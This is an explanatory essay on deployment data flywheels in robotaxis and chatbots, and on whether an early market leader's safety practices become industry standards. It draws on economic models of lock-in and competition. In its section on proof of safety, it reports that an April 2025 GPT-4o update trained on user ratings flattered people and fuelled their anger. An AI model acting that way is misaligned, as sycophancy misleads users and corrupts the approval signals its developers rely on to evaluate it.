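# Deployment data flywheels and whose safety standards prevail

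## Deployment data flywheels and de facto safety standards

A data flywheel is a loop in which use of a product yields data that improves the product, and the better product attracts more use. The usual examples are search engines, map services, self-driving cars and chatbots. The loop favours whoever starts it first, because an established developer (the incumbent) collects data that a developer trying to enter the market (the entrant) does not have. If the lead grows large enough, the entrant may never catch up.

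Every AI developer has some safety practices to limit harm, such as tests before release, limits on use, monitoring and incident reports. A practice is a de facto standard when most developers follow it although no law requires it. An incumbent with a commanding lead might set the safety standard for its whole industry, which could be good or bad depending on how careful the incumbent is. It might also set no standard, if its lead erodes or if rivals see no reason to copy its practices.

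### The loop in a car and in a chatbot

In driver assistance, self-driving software drives while a human supervises and stays responsible, whereas in driverless operation no human is ready to take over. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs driverless cars that carry cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) and cover millions of miles a week. The logs from those miles and comments from riders and local communities are the inputs to its flywheel, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

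Most of that material is uneventful, so companies next select the useful parts. In road tests with a person at the wheel, engineers can start from disengagements, when the self-driving system goes off and the human takes over. Cars with no one at the wheel don't produce these events, so Waymo instead runs a model it calls the Critic over the logs to flag poor driving, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking, and other software labels the flagged material. According to Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, customers' cars may generate telemetry continuously, but the company collects video clips only in limited scenarios. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites some evidence that selection helps, a 2024 result by Zheng and colleagues that adding rare scenarios to the training data helps more than adding scenarios at random.

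Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how Waymo generates a better way to have driven for each flagged event and trains the driving model on these corrected versions. The retrained model then drives in a simulator, where the Critic checks that the fix has worked. A safety-relevant update must pass a review against the twelve acceptance criteria introduced in Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) before it goes out to the fleet. The cars then drive on the new version, and the logging starts again.

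A chatbot flywheel has the same parts. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta logs the conversations and whether users give each reply a thumbs-up or a heart, ask for a different reply, or write again within ten minutes. It then removes material that fails privacy and safety checks, drops near-duplicates, and adjusts the mix so that, for instance, no single character supplies more than 3% of the sample.

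Paid annotators then compare pairs of replies and rewrite bad ones. Their choices train a separate reward model, which scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. The chat model generates several replies to real users' messages and is trained on those the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely. If a candidate version passes automated tests and testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour, Meta gives it to a random group of users, typically 10% of traffic, for a week. Meta compares that group with an equal group on the old version before deciding whether to release the candidate.

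Waymo's loop rewards safe, lawful and comfortable driving, while Meta's optimizes for engagement, which Nie and colleagues measure by how regularly and how much people use the characters. A flywheel improves whatever its developer chose to measure, which may or may not include safety.

### Learning across users and within one user

Across-user learning uses data pooled from all customers to improve a product for all of them, while within-user learning uses one customer's past use to improve it for that customer. Economists Hagiu and Wright (2020) illustrate the difference with Google Maps and the Nest thermostat in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, which models competition between firms that learn from their customers. Google Maps uses data from every driver with the app open to improve the traffic forecast that all drivers see. A Nest thermostat learns when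 one household likes the heating on.

Only across-user learning makes the product better for a new customer. A new user of a map app gets a forecast built on millions of other people's journeys, whereas a new thermostat has no data on its owner, and the neighbours' preferences do not help. Within-user learning does little to attract new customers, but it still protects the incumbent, because an existing customer who leaves has to start again with a product that has no data on them.

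Ratings pooled from all of a chatbot's users can improve the model that everyone gets, while a version customised for one firm improves only with that firm's use. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) gives the business edition of ChatGPT as a case where what the model learns inside a company does not carry over to the general product. A developer could therefore have an enormous number of users but a modest flywheel if most of the learning stays with each customer.

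### The learning curve

The learning curve is the relation between the amount of data a developer has and the quality of its product. In machine learning it often takes this form:

error = a·D^(-b)

Here D is the amount of data, a is a constant that depends on the task and the method, and b sets how steeply error falls as data grows. If b were 0.25, for example, doubling the data would cut error by about 16% (2^(-0.25) ≈ 0.84), and ten times the data would cut it by about 44% (10^(-0.25) ≈ 0.56).

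Now suppose that the incumbent always has ten times the entrant's data, and that the entrant starts with an error rate of 20%.

| Entrant's data | Incumbent's data | Entrant's error | Incumbent's error | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20.0% | 11.2% | 8.8 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 2.0% | 1.1% | 0.9 |

The incumbent's error is 44% lower in every row, but the absolute gap shrinks to a tenth of its original size. If the incumbent has k times the entrant's data D, the gap is a·D^(-b)·(1 − k^(-b)). As D grows, D^(-b) falls while the term in brackets stays constant.

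Whether customers care about the ratio or the gap depends on the product. Few people would notice one fewer bad film recommendation in every hundred. With cars, 44% fewer crashes is a large difference even when crashes are already rare. In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright similarly place most of the economic value of driving software in the improvement from 99% to 99.99% accuracy.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured learning curves in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They found that b usually fell between 0.07 and 0.35, a range that includes the 0.25 used here. Doubling the data removes about 5% of the error when b is 0.07 and about 22% when it is 0.35. Better model designs lowered a in their tests but did not change b.

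That last finding shows how an entrant can compete with less data. The market-entry threshold is the least data an entrant needs to match the incumbent's performance. If both use the same method, the threshold equals the incumbent's stock of data. But with b = 0.25, an entrant whose method cuts a in half needs only one-sixteenth as much.

Measured curves can also flatten sooner than the simple formula implies. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a simple camera-based driving model trained on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours cut the error in the car's predicted position three seconds ahead from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, a reduction of under 3%, compared with 16% in the illustration. The best-fitting curve included an error that no amount of data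 would remove, and on that curve a further 5% improvement would take about 273,000 more hours. Some of that irremovable error is probably due to the model's small size rather than to driving itself, since a larger model matched the 8,192-hour result with roughly 3,000 hours.

Useful data need not come from customers. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) found steady gains from larger models and more training on 447,000 hours of driving, all of it by human safety drivers. An entrant with enough money could hire drivers too. Waymo maintains that no quantity of human-driven or simulated miles can replace driverless ones. The company has an obvious interest in that being true, but if it is, the incumbent's advantage lies in data that only deployment supplies.

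### Training material and proof of safety

Deployment data can be used to prove that a product is safe as well as to train it. Suppose, again as an illustration, that human drivers have a certain kind of crash once in 100 million miles. The chance that a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers covers M million miles without such a crash is e^(-M/100), which drops below 5% at about M = 300. A company therefore needs some 300 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse than human drivers. Clever engineering can reduce the data a developer needs for training, but it does much less to reduce the miles needed for this kind of direct statistical proof. An entrant with only a few million miles cannot offer such proof, however good its software is.

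Waymo already uses its record in this way. It reports a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, based on well over 100 million driverless miles. But that record describes past versions of the software, which the flywheel keeps replacing, so the company still has to argue that the new version is at least as safe as those the record covers. It could do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

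Chatbot developers have weaker evidence to work with, because a thumbs-up is much easier to misread than a crash. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The changes included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the small group of users who tried the update liked it, while some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI launched it because of the users' reaction. Three days after the rollout finished, the company began withdrawing the update because the model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI had used users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so the test was likely to miss the fault that the training had encouraged.

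### How a practice becomes a de facto standard

A safety practice can become the norm by several routes, and not all of them require its originator to dominate the market.

The simplest way for a safety standard to spread is imitation. Developers publish what they do, and others copy it because it works or because it looks responsible. Waymo writes that it is "setting the standard for safe autonomous driving at scale", and a rival could immediately adopt similar acceptance criteria, but it could not copy the miles of driving that Waymo uses to show that it meets them. Among developers of general AI models, the easiest practice to copy is the safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what safeguards each requires.

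Customers can also impose the leader's tests on its competitors. A hospital or bank that has bought from the leader may write those tests into its next contract, and every bidder then has to pass them.

Practices spread more easily through shared suppliers and staff. Meta's character models inherited their safety standards from Llama 3.1, the model they started from, and an outside developer that builds on someone else's model may well do the same. Nie and colleagues list three co-authors who did the work at Meta and had moved to OpenAI or xAI by the time of publication. Practices could have spread between the companies this way, but the moves don't show that any particular one did.

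Finally, regulators looking for a workable rule may adopt what the leading company already does. The practice then becomes legally binding, even on firms that would never have chosen it. Governments can also target the company's lead through a data-sharing mandate, a law or court order that makes a company give rivals or authorities access to data it holds.

### Four claims and four views

The argument that flywheels let early deployers set safety standards depends on four separate claims:

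1. Use improves the product.
2. The improvement concentrates the market.
3. The leader's safety practice spreads.
4. The practice that spreads is a careful one.

People often conflate four claims: that use improves a product, that this improvement gives the company a lasting lead, that other firms adopt the leader's safety practices, and that those practices are careful. Any of them can fail while the others hold. Use made ChatGPT worse for a few days in April 2025. Smart thermostats improve with use, but Hagiu and Wright point out that Nest, which was first to market, faces strong competition from ecobee and Honeywell because a thermostat learns most of what it needs quickly. Other firms may not adopt a dominant firm's precautions if they are expensive and no customer asks for them. And a company that leads because it released early may have done so by testing less, in which case lax testing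 is the practice that spreads.

Different judgements about these claims lead to four views about whose safety standards prevail. The first is that the early leader's do, because its data keeps it ahead and the rest of the industry copies its practices, buys from it or is held to the standard it sets. The second is that data leads fade too quickly for any leader to set the standard, since returns diminish and entrants find better methods or other sources of data. The third, more pessimistic view is that less cautious rivals win, because caution slows deployment and slower deployment means less data. The fourth is that the flywheel plays only a small part, and that accidents and the public rules that follow them will decide which precautions everyone takes.

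## The view that the early leader's safety practices prevail

The argument that the early leader sets the safety standard depends on two claims. The first is that an early market lead lasts. It comes from economists who study increasing returns, where a technology becomes more valuable to each adopter as more people adopt it. The second is that the market leader's safety practices become the norm. This claim needs a separate argument because the economists' models don't include safety.

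### Early chance and lock-in

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever technology is worth more to them at the time and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies improve with adoption because use reveals faults and leads to better versions.

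Suppose that people get 2.5 units of value from having the technology they naturally prefer, plus one unit for every earlier adopter of the technology they choose. Someone who prefers B will still choose B when A is one or two adopters ahead, but will choose A once it is three ahead. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead can only grow. Here is one run with ten people, five of each kind:

| Arrival | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
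|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural preference | A | A | B | A | A | B | B | B | B | A |
| Choice | A | A | B | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| A's lead | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

A wins by nine to one. If the same ten people arrive in reverse order, B wins by nine to one.

When the two technologies start level, each has an even chance of taking the market. If A starts with one adopter, its chance rises to two-thirds, and with two it rises to five-sixths, even if millions of adopters are still to come. A tiny head start therefore greatly improves the odds, and the case for the early deployer rests on the same reasoning.

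Arthur concludes that nobody can predict the winner from people's preferences and the technologies' features alone. The winner may also be the worse of the two in the long run, since the loser might have improved faster if people had adopted it. Once the market has locked in, a small tax or subsidy will not reverse the outcome. In the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur adds that people's expectations about what later adopters will choose can make lock-in more likely.

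The model has two limits when applied to data flywheels. Both technologies can survive if the gains from adoption run out, as they do when extra data brings diminishing returns. Also, nobody in the model owns A or B, so nobody can cut prices to build or break an early lead. A company with a flywheel can cut prices to build its lead, and a rich rival can cut prices to break it.

### The typewriter keyboard

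*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes the best-known historical example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter to stop the typebars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over the machine in 1873 and finished the QWERTY layout. By the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and competitors were beginning to sell typewriters that avoided the jamming problem and had other layouts.

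Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its first users learned it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Employers bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew them, and typists learned QWERTY because employers had the machines. Retraining a typist was expensive, but a manufacturer could change its keyboard cheaply. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

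David argues that the industry settled on the wrong keyboard layout. August Dvorak patented an alternative in the 1930s, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s appeared to show that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. In *Typing Errors* (1996), an article for the magazine Reason, they criticize the Navy study. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard, and their average speed rose by 75%, while 18 typists given extra QWERTY training improved by 28%. But the study compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. They also cite a report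 that Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, ran the experiment himself.

*Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite favour Dvorak's layout by only 2.3% to 6.2%. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of people staying with an inferior product in a 2009 laboratory experiment.

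QWERTY did grow from a small early lead into a lasting standard, whichever layout was better. But if it was nearly as good as its rivals, its survival doesn't show that an early lead can hold off a clearly superior product. The example therefore supports a modest version of the claim about flywheels, in which the first company keeps its lead over rivals of similar quality.

In *Path Dependence* (1998), Liebowitz and Margolis count lock-in as a market failure only if a better option was available, people could have known about it, and switching would have been worth the cost. A choice that looks bad only in hindsight does not qualify. A careless safety norm would qualify if companies knew of affordable safeguards but none would adopt one alone. It would not if nobody understood the danger when the norm formed, which is quite likely with a new technology.

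### How user data tips a market

Typewriter lock-in arose because typists and typewriters had to match. A search engine works well for one person even if the neighbours use another, so lock-in in such markets needs a different mechanism. *Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) provides one, and an earlier version of the paper names search engines, maps and self-driving cars as markets where the mechanism applies.

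In their model two firms compete on quality, and the better product gets more users. Each use produces data about what people want, and those data make the next improvement cheaper. The cost of an improvement is:

cost = γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

Here x is the size of the improvement, and D is the firm's share of users in the previous period. γ sets how hard it is to innovate at all, and α sets how much user data helps. If γ = 1, α = 0.5, and both firms want an improvement of 0.4, a leader with 80% of users pays 0.12 and a rival with 20% pays 0.24.

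A leader that can improve at half the cost will tend to widen the gap, which brings it more users and lowers its costs again. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that, from almost any starting point, the market eventually tips, and one firm captures all the demand. The firms take turns investing. With the constants above, both firms keep customers throughout 20 turns from at most 11% of the possible starting gaps in quality, and throughout 40 turns from only about 1%. After the market tips, the losing firm never wins it back. It can hire the leader's engineers, but they can't bring the user data with them.

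Both firms then innovate less. The smaller firm sees little point in making improvements because it knows that the leader can match them more cheaply. The leader knows that its rival has given up, so it spends less too. If the firms care only about current profits, the smaller one wins back a few customers whenever it is its turn to invest, and the leader promptly recovers them. If they care enough about the future, the leader pushes its rival out completely and stops investing. It keeps collecting data, which now deter the rival from returning because the leader could use them to improve quickly.

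If users care about safety, and the leader has been improving it partly to attract them, the leader loses that reason to improve once the market tips. Its safety practices would still set a lasting standard, but they could stay roughly where they were.

The result depends on the assumption that quality can rise without limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that if quality had an upper limit, the smaller firm would catch up as the leader approached that limit. Diminishing returns to data are therefore the main threat to this part of the case.

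### Why an early start makes experiments affordable

A company can learn only so much from data on satisfied customers using familiar features. It also has to try things that may not work, and a failed trial annoys the user who gets it. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) studies how competition affects a firm's willingness to run such trials.

In the model, two firms face the same multi-armed bandit problem. Each has the same ten options, which might be ten ways of ranking search results, and does not know how often each one satisfies users. In the main simulations, 2,000 users arrive one at a time and choose the firm with the better average result over its last 100 users. The chosen firm picks an option and sees whether it satisfied the user. Each firm learns only from its own users.

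A greedy firm always picks the option that looks best so far. If one option has satisfied six users out of ten and another one out of two, it uses the first. An exploring firm sometimes tries the second, which is probably worse but could be much better. The most advanced explorer in the study uses Thompson sampling, a method that picks each option with a probability equal to the chance, given the evidence so far, that it is the best. Without competition, this method beats the greedy one in the long run.

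Competition can reverse that result. In one set of simulations, where the options varied widely in quality, each firm served 20 users of its own before the contest began. The exploring firm then won only 31% of the users against a greedy rival. Its early experiments damaged its reputation, so it lost users and had less data with which to recover. On average, one firm won every user after the first 68 of the 2,000. But when each firm served 250 users of its own first, the exploring firm won 72%.

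Early entry gives the incumbent such a protected period. When Aridor and colleagues let one firm serve 200 extra users before the other arrived, the incumbent did best by exploring, whatever the entrant did. The entrant did best by being greedy, but still won only 12% of users against an exploring incumbent. Users were better off overall than when two firms started together, because the early firm had searched properly for good options. When one option was better than nine equal ones, however, exploring carried no early penalty, and greed was no longer always the entrant's best strategy.

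A head start gives the incumbent both data and a reputation. To separate their effects, Aridor and colleagues reran the contest twice, once with the incumbent's early results left out of its reputation score and once with the early data deleted from its algorithm's memory. The table shows the share of users won by a greedy entrant in the simulations with widely varying options.

| What the incumbent keeps from its head start | Entrant's share against an exploring incumbent | Entrant's share against a greedy incumbent |
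|---|---|---|
| Data and reputation | 12% | 30% |
| Data only | 15% | 33% |
| Reputation only | 34% | 33% |

When the incumbent explored, the data alone were worth almost as much as the data and reputation together, whereas for a greedy incumbent data and reputation were each worth about the same. An early deployer thus gets much more from its head start if it uses the time to find out what works, since repeating the same few choices produces less informative data.

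The results also depend on how quickly users leave a firm that falls behind. When 10% of users chose at random, an exploring firm that started at the same time as a greedy rival saw its share rise from 43% after 2,000 users to 76% after 10,000. With no random users, its share stayed at about 30%. Real customers have habits and contracts and often don't compare products, so real markets may give exploring firms more time than the harshest version of the model does.

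The model applies to safety only by analogy, because its firms try to maximise only their number of users. Many safety measures resemble exploration in that they lose a firm users now but may benefit it later. A chatbot that refuses doubtful requests will lose some customers to a less careful rival, as will a robotaxi company that spends an extra year testing before it enters a city. An incumbent with a head start can bear that loss more easily than an entrant, which is probably the best argument for expecting an early leader to be careful.

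But exploration can also put users at risk. If the untried option is a new driving manoeuvre, the greedy firm is the cautious one, and the incumbent is freest to experiment on the public during its protected period.

### From a market lead to a safety norm

If a flywheel has given one company most of the market, its rivals have reasons to copy its safety practices, though much stronger reasons for some practices than for others.

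Safety tests are fairly easy to copy. The leader has already done the work of finding out which ones are useful, and customers who have seen its results will ask other companies for the same figures. A rival that invents its own test has to persuade people that it didn't choose the test to flatter its product. After an accident, a company that used the leader's tests can also defend itself by pointing out that it checked everything the most experienced firm checks.

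Some tests require data that only the leader has. A robotaxi company that cannot match Waymo's driverless miles will have to persuade customers and regulators to accept other evidence, such as a safety case built on simulation and closed-track tests.

Incident reporting can spread because customers may think worse of companies that don't report. If the leader publishes its accident rate and nine rivals don't, customers may assume that each of the nine has the group's average rate. The safest of the nine then gains by publishing its own. This makes the average of the remaining eight worse, so the safest of those has a reason to publish too, and this continues until only the worst company is silent. The process fails if customers don't read the reports or can't trust them, or if companies define accidents differently.

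Limits on use are harder to spread because a rival can drop them and serve the customers the leader turns away. The limits still apply to businesses that build on the leader's models, and these businesses may stay because switching can be costly.

These pressures spread bad practices as readily as good ones. If one of two equally skilled companies tests its product for two years before release and the other for six months, the second reaches the market eighteen months earlier. If the models above are right, that head start may decide who leads. Customers and rivals then come to see six months of testing as normal and two years as excessive, even though nobody has shown that six months is enough.

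Copying the leader's safety practices also spreads its mistakes. OpenAI's release test did not stop a flattering version of GPT-4o, and any company that had adopted the same test would probably have missed the fault too. The industry wastes some effort when every developer runs its own tests, but it is more likely to notice what the leader overlooked.

The early leader is more likely to be careful where carelessness delays or ends deployment. Carelessness could have that effect if a regulator demands strong evidence before issuing a permit, or if one bad accident can force a company out of the market. The leader is less likely to be careful where it can release a product to millions of people at once and the harm is slow to appear or hard to trace.

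### When copying is expensive

The weakest step in the case is the assumption that rivals will copy safeguards that cost them money. Typewriter makers adopted QWERTY because the change was cheap and their customers' typists needed it. Most safeguards don't meet both conditions. A keyboard layout becomes more useful to a manufacturer when its competitors use it too, but a limit on dangerous requests does not. If anything, a company has more reason to drop the limit when its competitors keep it, because it can then attract users who dislike the limit.

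Leaving conscience and legal duties aside, a rival gains from adopting a safeguard only if:

cost of the safeguard < profit from the customers it wins + accident costs the company avoids

The leader's market share does not directly affect whether a rival gains from adopting a safeguard. If a safeguard costs the rival $10 million a year, brings in $2 million of profit from customers who insist on it and saves $3 million in expected accident costs, adopting it loses the rival $5 million, whether the leader has 50% of the market or 95%. If large buyers start to demand the leader's safeguard in their contracts, and the profit from such customers rises to $8 million, the rival gains $1 million by adopting it. The leader's size may help to create that demand, but the demand could just as well exist without it.

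The inequality includes only the accident costs that the company itself pays. Harm to people who never find out its cause, or who cannot sue, gives the company no financial reason to act. A safeguard can therefore be well worth having for society and still be a bad investment for every firm in the market.

This problem is worse under the economic models that support the first half of the argument. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's tipped market, the smaller firm has almost stopped investing in quality that users notice, so it is unlikely to spend money on safeguards they don't notice. In Aridor and colleagues' model, an entrant usually does best with the strategy that pleases users immediately. In both models, the conditions that secure the leader's position also encourage its rivals to neglect safety. AI laboratories have copied one another's safety frameworks, but publishing a framework costs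 far less than delaying a product to comply with it.

A company with 90% of the market determines the precautions behind 90% of use even if no rival copies it, so a defender of the view could reply that the rivals' behaviour hardly matters. But if the rivals' products cause ten times as much harm per use, they cause slightly more than half of all the harm. And for a harm that needs to happen only once, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, a single careless company with a tiny market share could be enough.

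## The view that data advantages fade too fast to set standards

A company can set its industry's safety standard through market share only while it keeps that share. Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, in which one firm ends up with every customer, assumes that quality can rise without limit and leaves out prices. When there is a limit to what firms can learn and they can compete on price, a firm with less data sometimes wins.

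### Two firms that learn from their customers

Hagiu and Wright model an incumbent and an entrant that compete for the same identical customers in period after period. The value of a firm's product to a customer is:

value = s + f(N)

Here s is what the product is worth without any data, N is the number of periods in which the firm has served the market, and f is its learning curve. The curve rises until the firm has learned all it can, then stays flat. In each period the firms set prices, and everyone buys from the firm with the better offer.

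A firm may sell below cost to win customers, because their data will make its product more valuable later. The more it still has to learn, the bigger the discount it can afford. The firm whose product offers more total value, now and in the future, therefore wins, even if it starts with less data.

Suppose the two products would be equally good without data, and value one period from now counts for 0.9 times as much as the same value today. The incumbent has finished learning, and its data are worth 10 to each customer in every period. The entrant has a better algorithm, so its data would be worth nothing in the first period, 6 in the second and 12 from then on. Over all periods, the incumbent's data are worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, and the entrant's are worth 102.6. The entrant wins from the start by charging little enough to make up for its poor first version. If value one period from now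 counted for only 0.8 times as much, the totals would be 50 and 43.2, and the incumbent would keep the market.

If the incumbent also had the better algorithm, its data would again be worth 12, and the entrant would start 12 behind. The entrant could still win with a product that was 1.74 better in some way unrelated to data, because it would need only two periods to catch up. If the same learning took ten equal steps, the entrant would need an advantage of about 5. An incumbent is safest when it has already learned a lot from its data and an entrant would take a long time to learn as much.

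A method that lets both firms learn faster from data can help either the incumbent or the entrant. If both products are already improving with data, it helps the entrant, because the incumbent's lead ends sooner. If neither firm has enough data to make its product useful yet, it helps the incumbent, which reaches the useful stage first.

A lead can last in Hagiu and Wright's basic model, where whichever firm wins one period wins every later one. Their result also depends on prices. If both products had to be free, customers in the first example would compare 10 with 0 and stay with the incumbent for good, although the entrant would have served them better in the long run. Free chatbots and search engines are closer to this case, so an entrant there has to subsidize its early customers some other way, such as by giving away a model that is expensive to run.

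### Why a data flywheel is usually weaker than a network

An ordinary network effect makes a service, such as a messaging app, more valuable to each user because other people use it. People hesitate to leave unless they expect their friends to leave too, which protects the incumbent. A product that learns from data may not have this protection, because if customers can switch freely, each can choose the best product today and switch tomorrow without predicting what others will do. Within-user learning makes it harder for a customer to leave, but it gives them no reason to care how many others stay.

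Customers' expectations do matter when a product combines across-user and within-user learning. Someone who would lose their personal history with a product by switching wants to start with the firm that will also have everyone else's data. Hagiu and Wright analyse two free products that start without data. Suppose pooled data will be worth 4 to each user and a personal history 2, one use is enough to build the history, and the discount factor is again 0.9. If everyone expects the incumbent to win, the entrant is certain to win only if its product is better by at least 1.8, which is 0.9 times the smaller of the two gains. If either kind of learning were worth nothing, any advantage would be enough.

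Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from this effect in search, even though Bing is free to try. A chatbot that remembers each user and learns from everybody's ratings meets the same conditions.

Even so, Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, expect such effects to be weaker than ordinary network effects in most markets. An entrant can buy data or write a better algorithm, whereas a messaging app without users can only recruit them. The gains from more data often stop early, and a few large farms or hospitals may supply all the data a product needs. Customers also rarely see how other people's use improves a product, so few will choose one merely because they expect it to become popular.

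A company with a data flywheel also has to keep collecting, cleaning and processing data, and its lead may shrink if it stops. Hagiu contrasts this with Craigslist, a classified advertising website where buyers and sellers attract one another with little help from the company. Craigslist therefore needed only 50 employees to bring in about $660 million in 2021.

### When a better product overtakes a bigger stock of data

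Halaburda, Markovich and Yehezkel (2026), in *When does quality beat data?*, study free products whose users have different tastes. The entrant has the better basic product and the incumbent has a stock of data. Data lose some of their value each period, but a firm keeps them after the users who supplied them have left. The entrant gains market share if:

β < (v − 1)/D + θ(1 − γ)

β is how much users benefit from data, v − 1 is the entrant's advantage in basic quality, and D is the incumbent's initial stock of data. θ measures how strongly users' tastes differ, and γ is the fraction of the data's value that survives from one period to the next.

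In one of the paper's illustrations, v − 1 is 0.1, D and γ are both 0.5, and θ is 1, so the threshold is 0.7. The table shows what the model's formulas give for values of β just below and just above the threshold.

| Period after entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant's share if β = 0.65 | 41% | 44% | 49% | 56% | 66% | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Entrant's share if β = 0.75 | 33% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

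When β is 0.65, the incumbent has 59% of users in the first period and eventually loses them all, so a majority share is poor evidence of a lasting lead. The direction of change is better evidence, because in this model a firm that gains share between two periods keeps gaining. But a small difference in β reverses the outcome, and in a real market nobody can measure the benefit of data to users that precisely.

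Data that age quickly help the entrant. If data kept only 30% of their value each period, the threshold would rise to 0.9. Strong differences in taste also help the entrant, because the incumbent has a harder time winning back users who prefer the entrant's style.

In Hagiu and Wright's model, more valuable data can help the entrant, which has more to gain from each new customer and will offer a bigger discount. Halaburda and colleagues find instead, in a newer model, that more valuable data strengthen the incumbent. They attribute the difference to the varied tastes of users in their model, but the model's lack of prices probably matters too, since an entrant with a free product has no discount to offer.

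In both rows of the table, one firm ends up with the whole market. With these numbers, two firms survive in the long run only if β is below 0.45. So when an incumbent loses its lead, a new dominant firm usually replaces it, and the new firm's safety practices may be better or worse.

### The sceptics' evidence

The International Center for Law & Economics and the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, two research centres that oppose new competition rules for AI, have argued at length that data advantages are overrated. The International Center told the US Justice Department that current worries about competition in AI may be unwarranted. Both centres are arguing for a policy as well as describing a market, so their examples deserve scrutiny.

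Manne and Auer (2024), in *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (International Center for Law & Economics), argue that a company needs enough data rather than the most data. They cite reviews that found little sign of increasing returns to data. Abbott and Marar (2026), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (Mercatus), add that having the right data matters more than having a lot of it. They argue that a facial recognition system for a large American city will be more accurate if it learns from 100,000 varied faces than from a million faces of one sex or race.

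Entrants can get data without customers by collecting public web pages, licensing private collections or generating synthetic data, which consists of artificial examples that imitate real ones. Abbott and Marar cite an experiment in which an image model trained only on synthetic pictures outperformed models trained on the corresponding real pictures. They accept that synthetic data can't fully replace real data, partly because it reproduces the gaps and biases of the sample it imitates.

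The sceptics' most striking evidence is the success of companies that began with no user base. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Meta had spent years on chatbots and had perhaps the world's largest collection of real conversations, and Google also had far more user data than OpenAI. ChatGPT still became the leading chatbot, and Midjourney, a small company, likewise became a leader in image generation. Two years later, according to a count that Abbott and Marar cite, 17 laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4.

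Data from one product may be of little use in another. Hagiu and Wright quote the founder of x.ai, a start-up whose software arranged meetings by email, as saying that Google had no relevant data despite owning Gmail and Google Calendar. Google's records contained no negotiations between a software agent and a person.

A data flywheel, however, uses data from a product to improve that same product. OpenAI was the early deployer in chatbots, and by Abbott and Marar's own figures ChatGPT still had the largest share of users in December 2025. Its success against Google and Meta therefore doesn't show that early deployers lose their lead. Google's victory over Yahoo is a better example for the sceptics, because Yahoo had more users and data in the same market but Google had a better method of ranking pages.

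Companies can also keep a lead for reasons unrelated to user data. Vipra and Korinek (2024) expect economies of scale and scope to concentrate the market for the most capable AI models, but expect intense competition among less capable ones. Abbott and Marar's list of successful entrants includes Anthropic, which had raised about $5 billion by March 2024. Few companies can raise that much to enter the market, even if data are easy to buy.

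Radsch (2026) objects in *Layered Data Layered Power* that market power depends increasingly on controlling how future data are generated and who can access them, and less on the data a company already has. An entrant that buys last year's conversations has good training data for last year's product, but it still needs current users to find out how people react to a new one.

### Why rare cases keep their value

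Hagiu and Wright themselves give the best reply to the argument from diminishing returns. They point out that some products have to handle edge cases, which are rare situations such as a dust storm on the road or an unusual search query.

If there are 1,000 kinds of road hazard and a car meets each kind once every 10 million miles on average, a company with 1 million miles will have met about 95 of them. A company with 100 million miles will almost certainly have met them all. Both will have seen thousands of ordinary left turns. A test made up mostly of ordinary driving would show almost no difference between the two companies, so someone looking only at that test would conclude that extra data had stopped helping.

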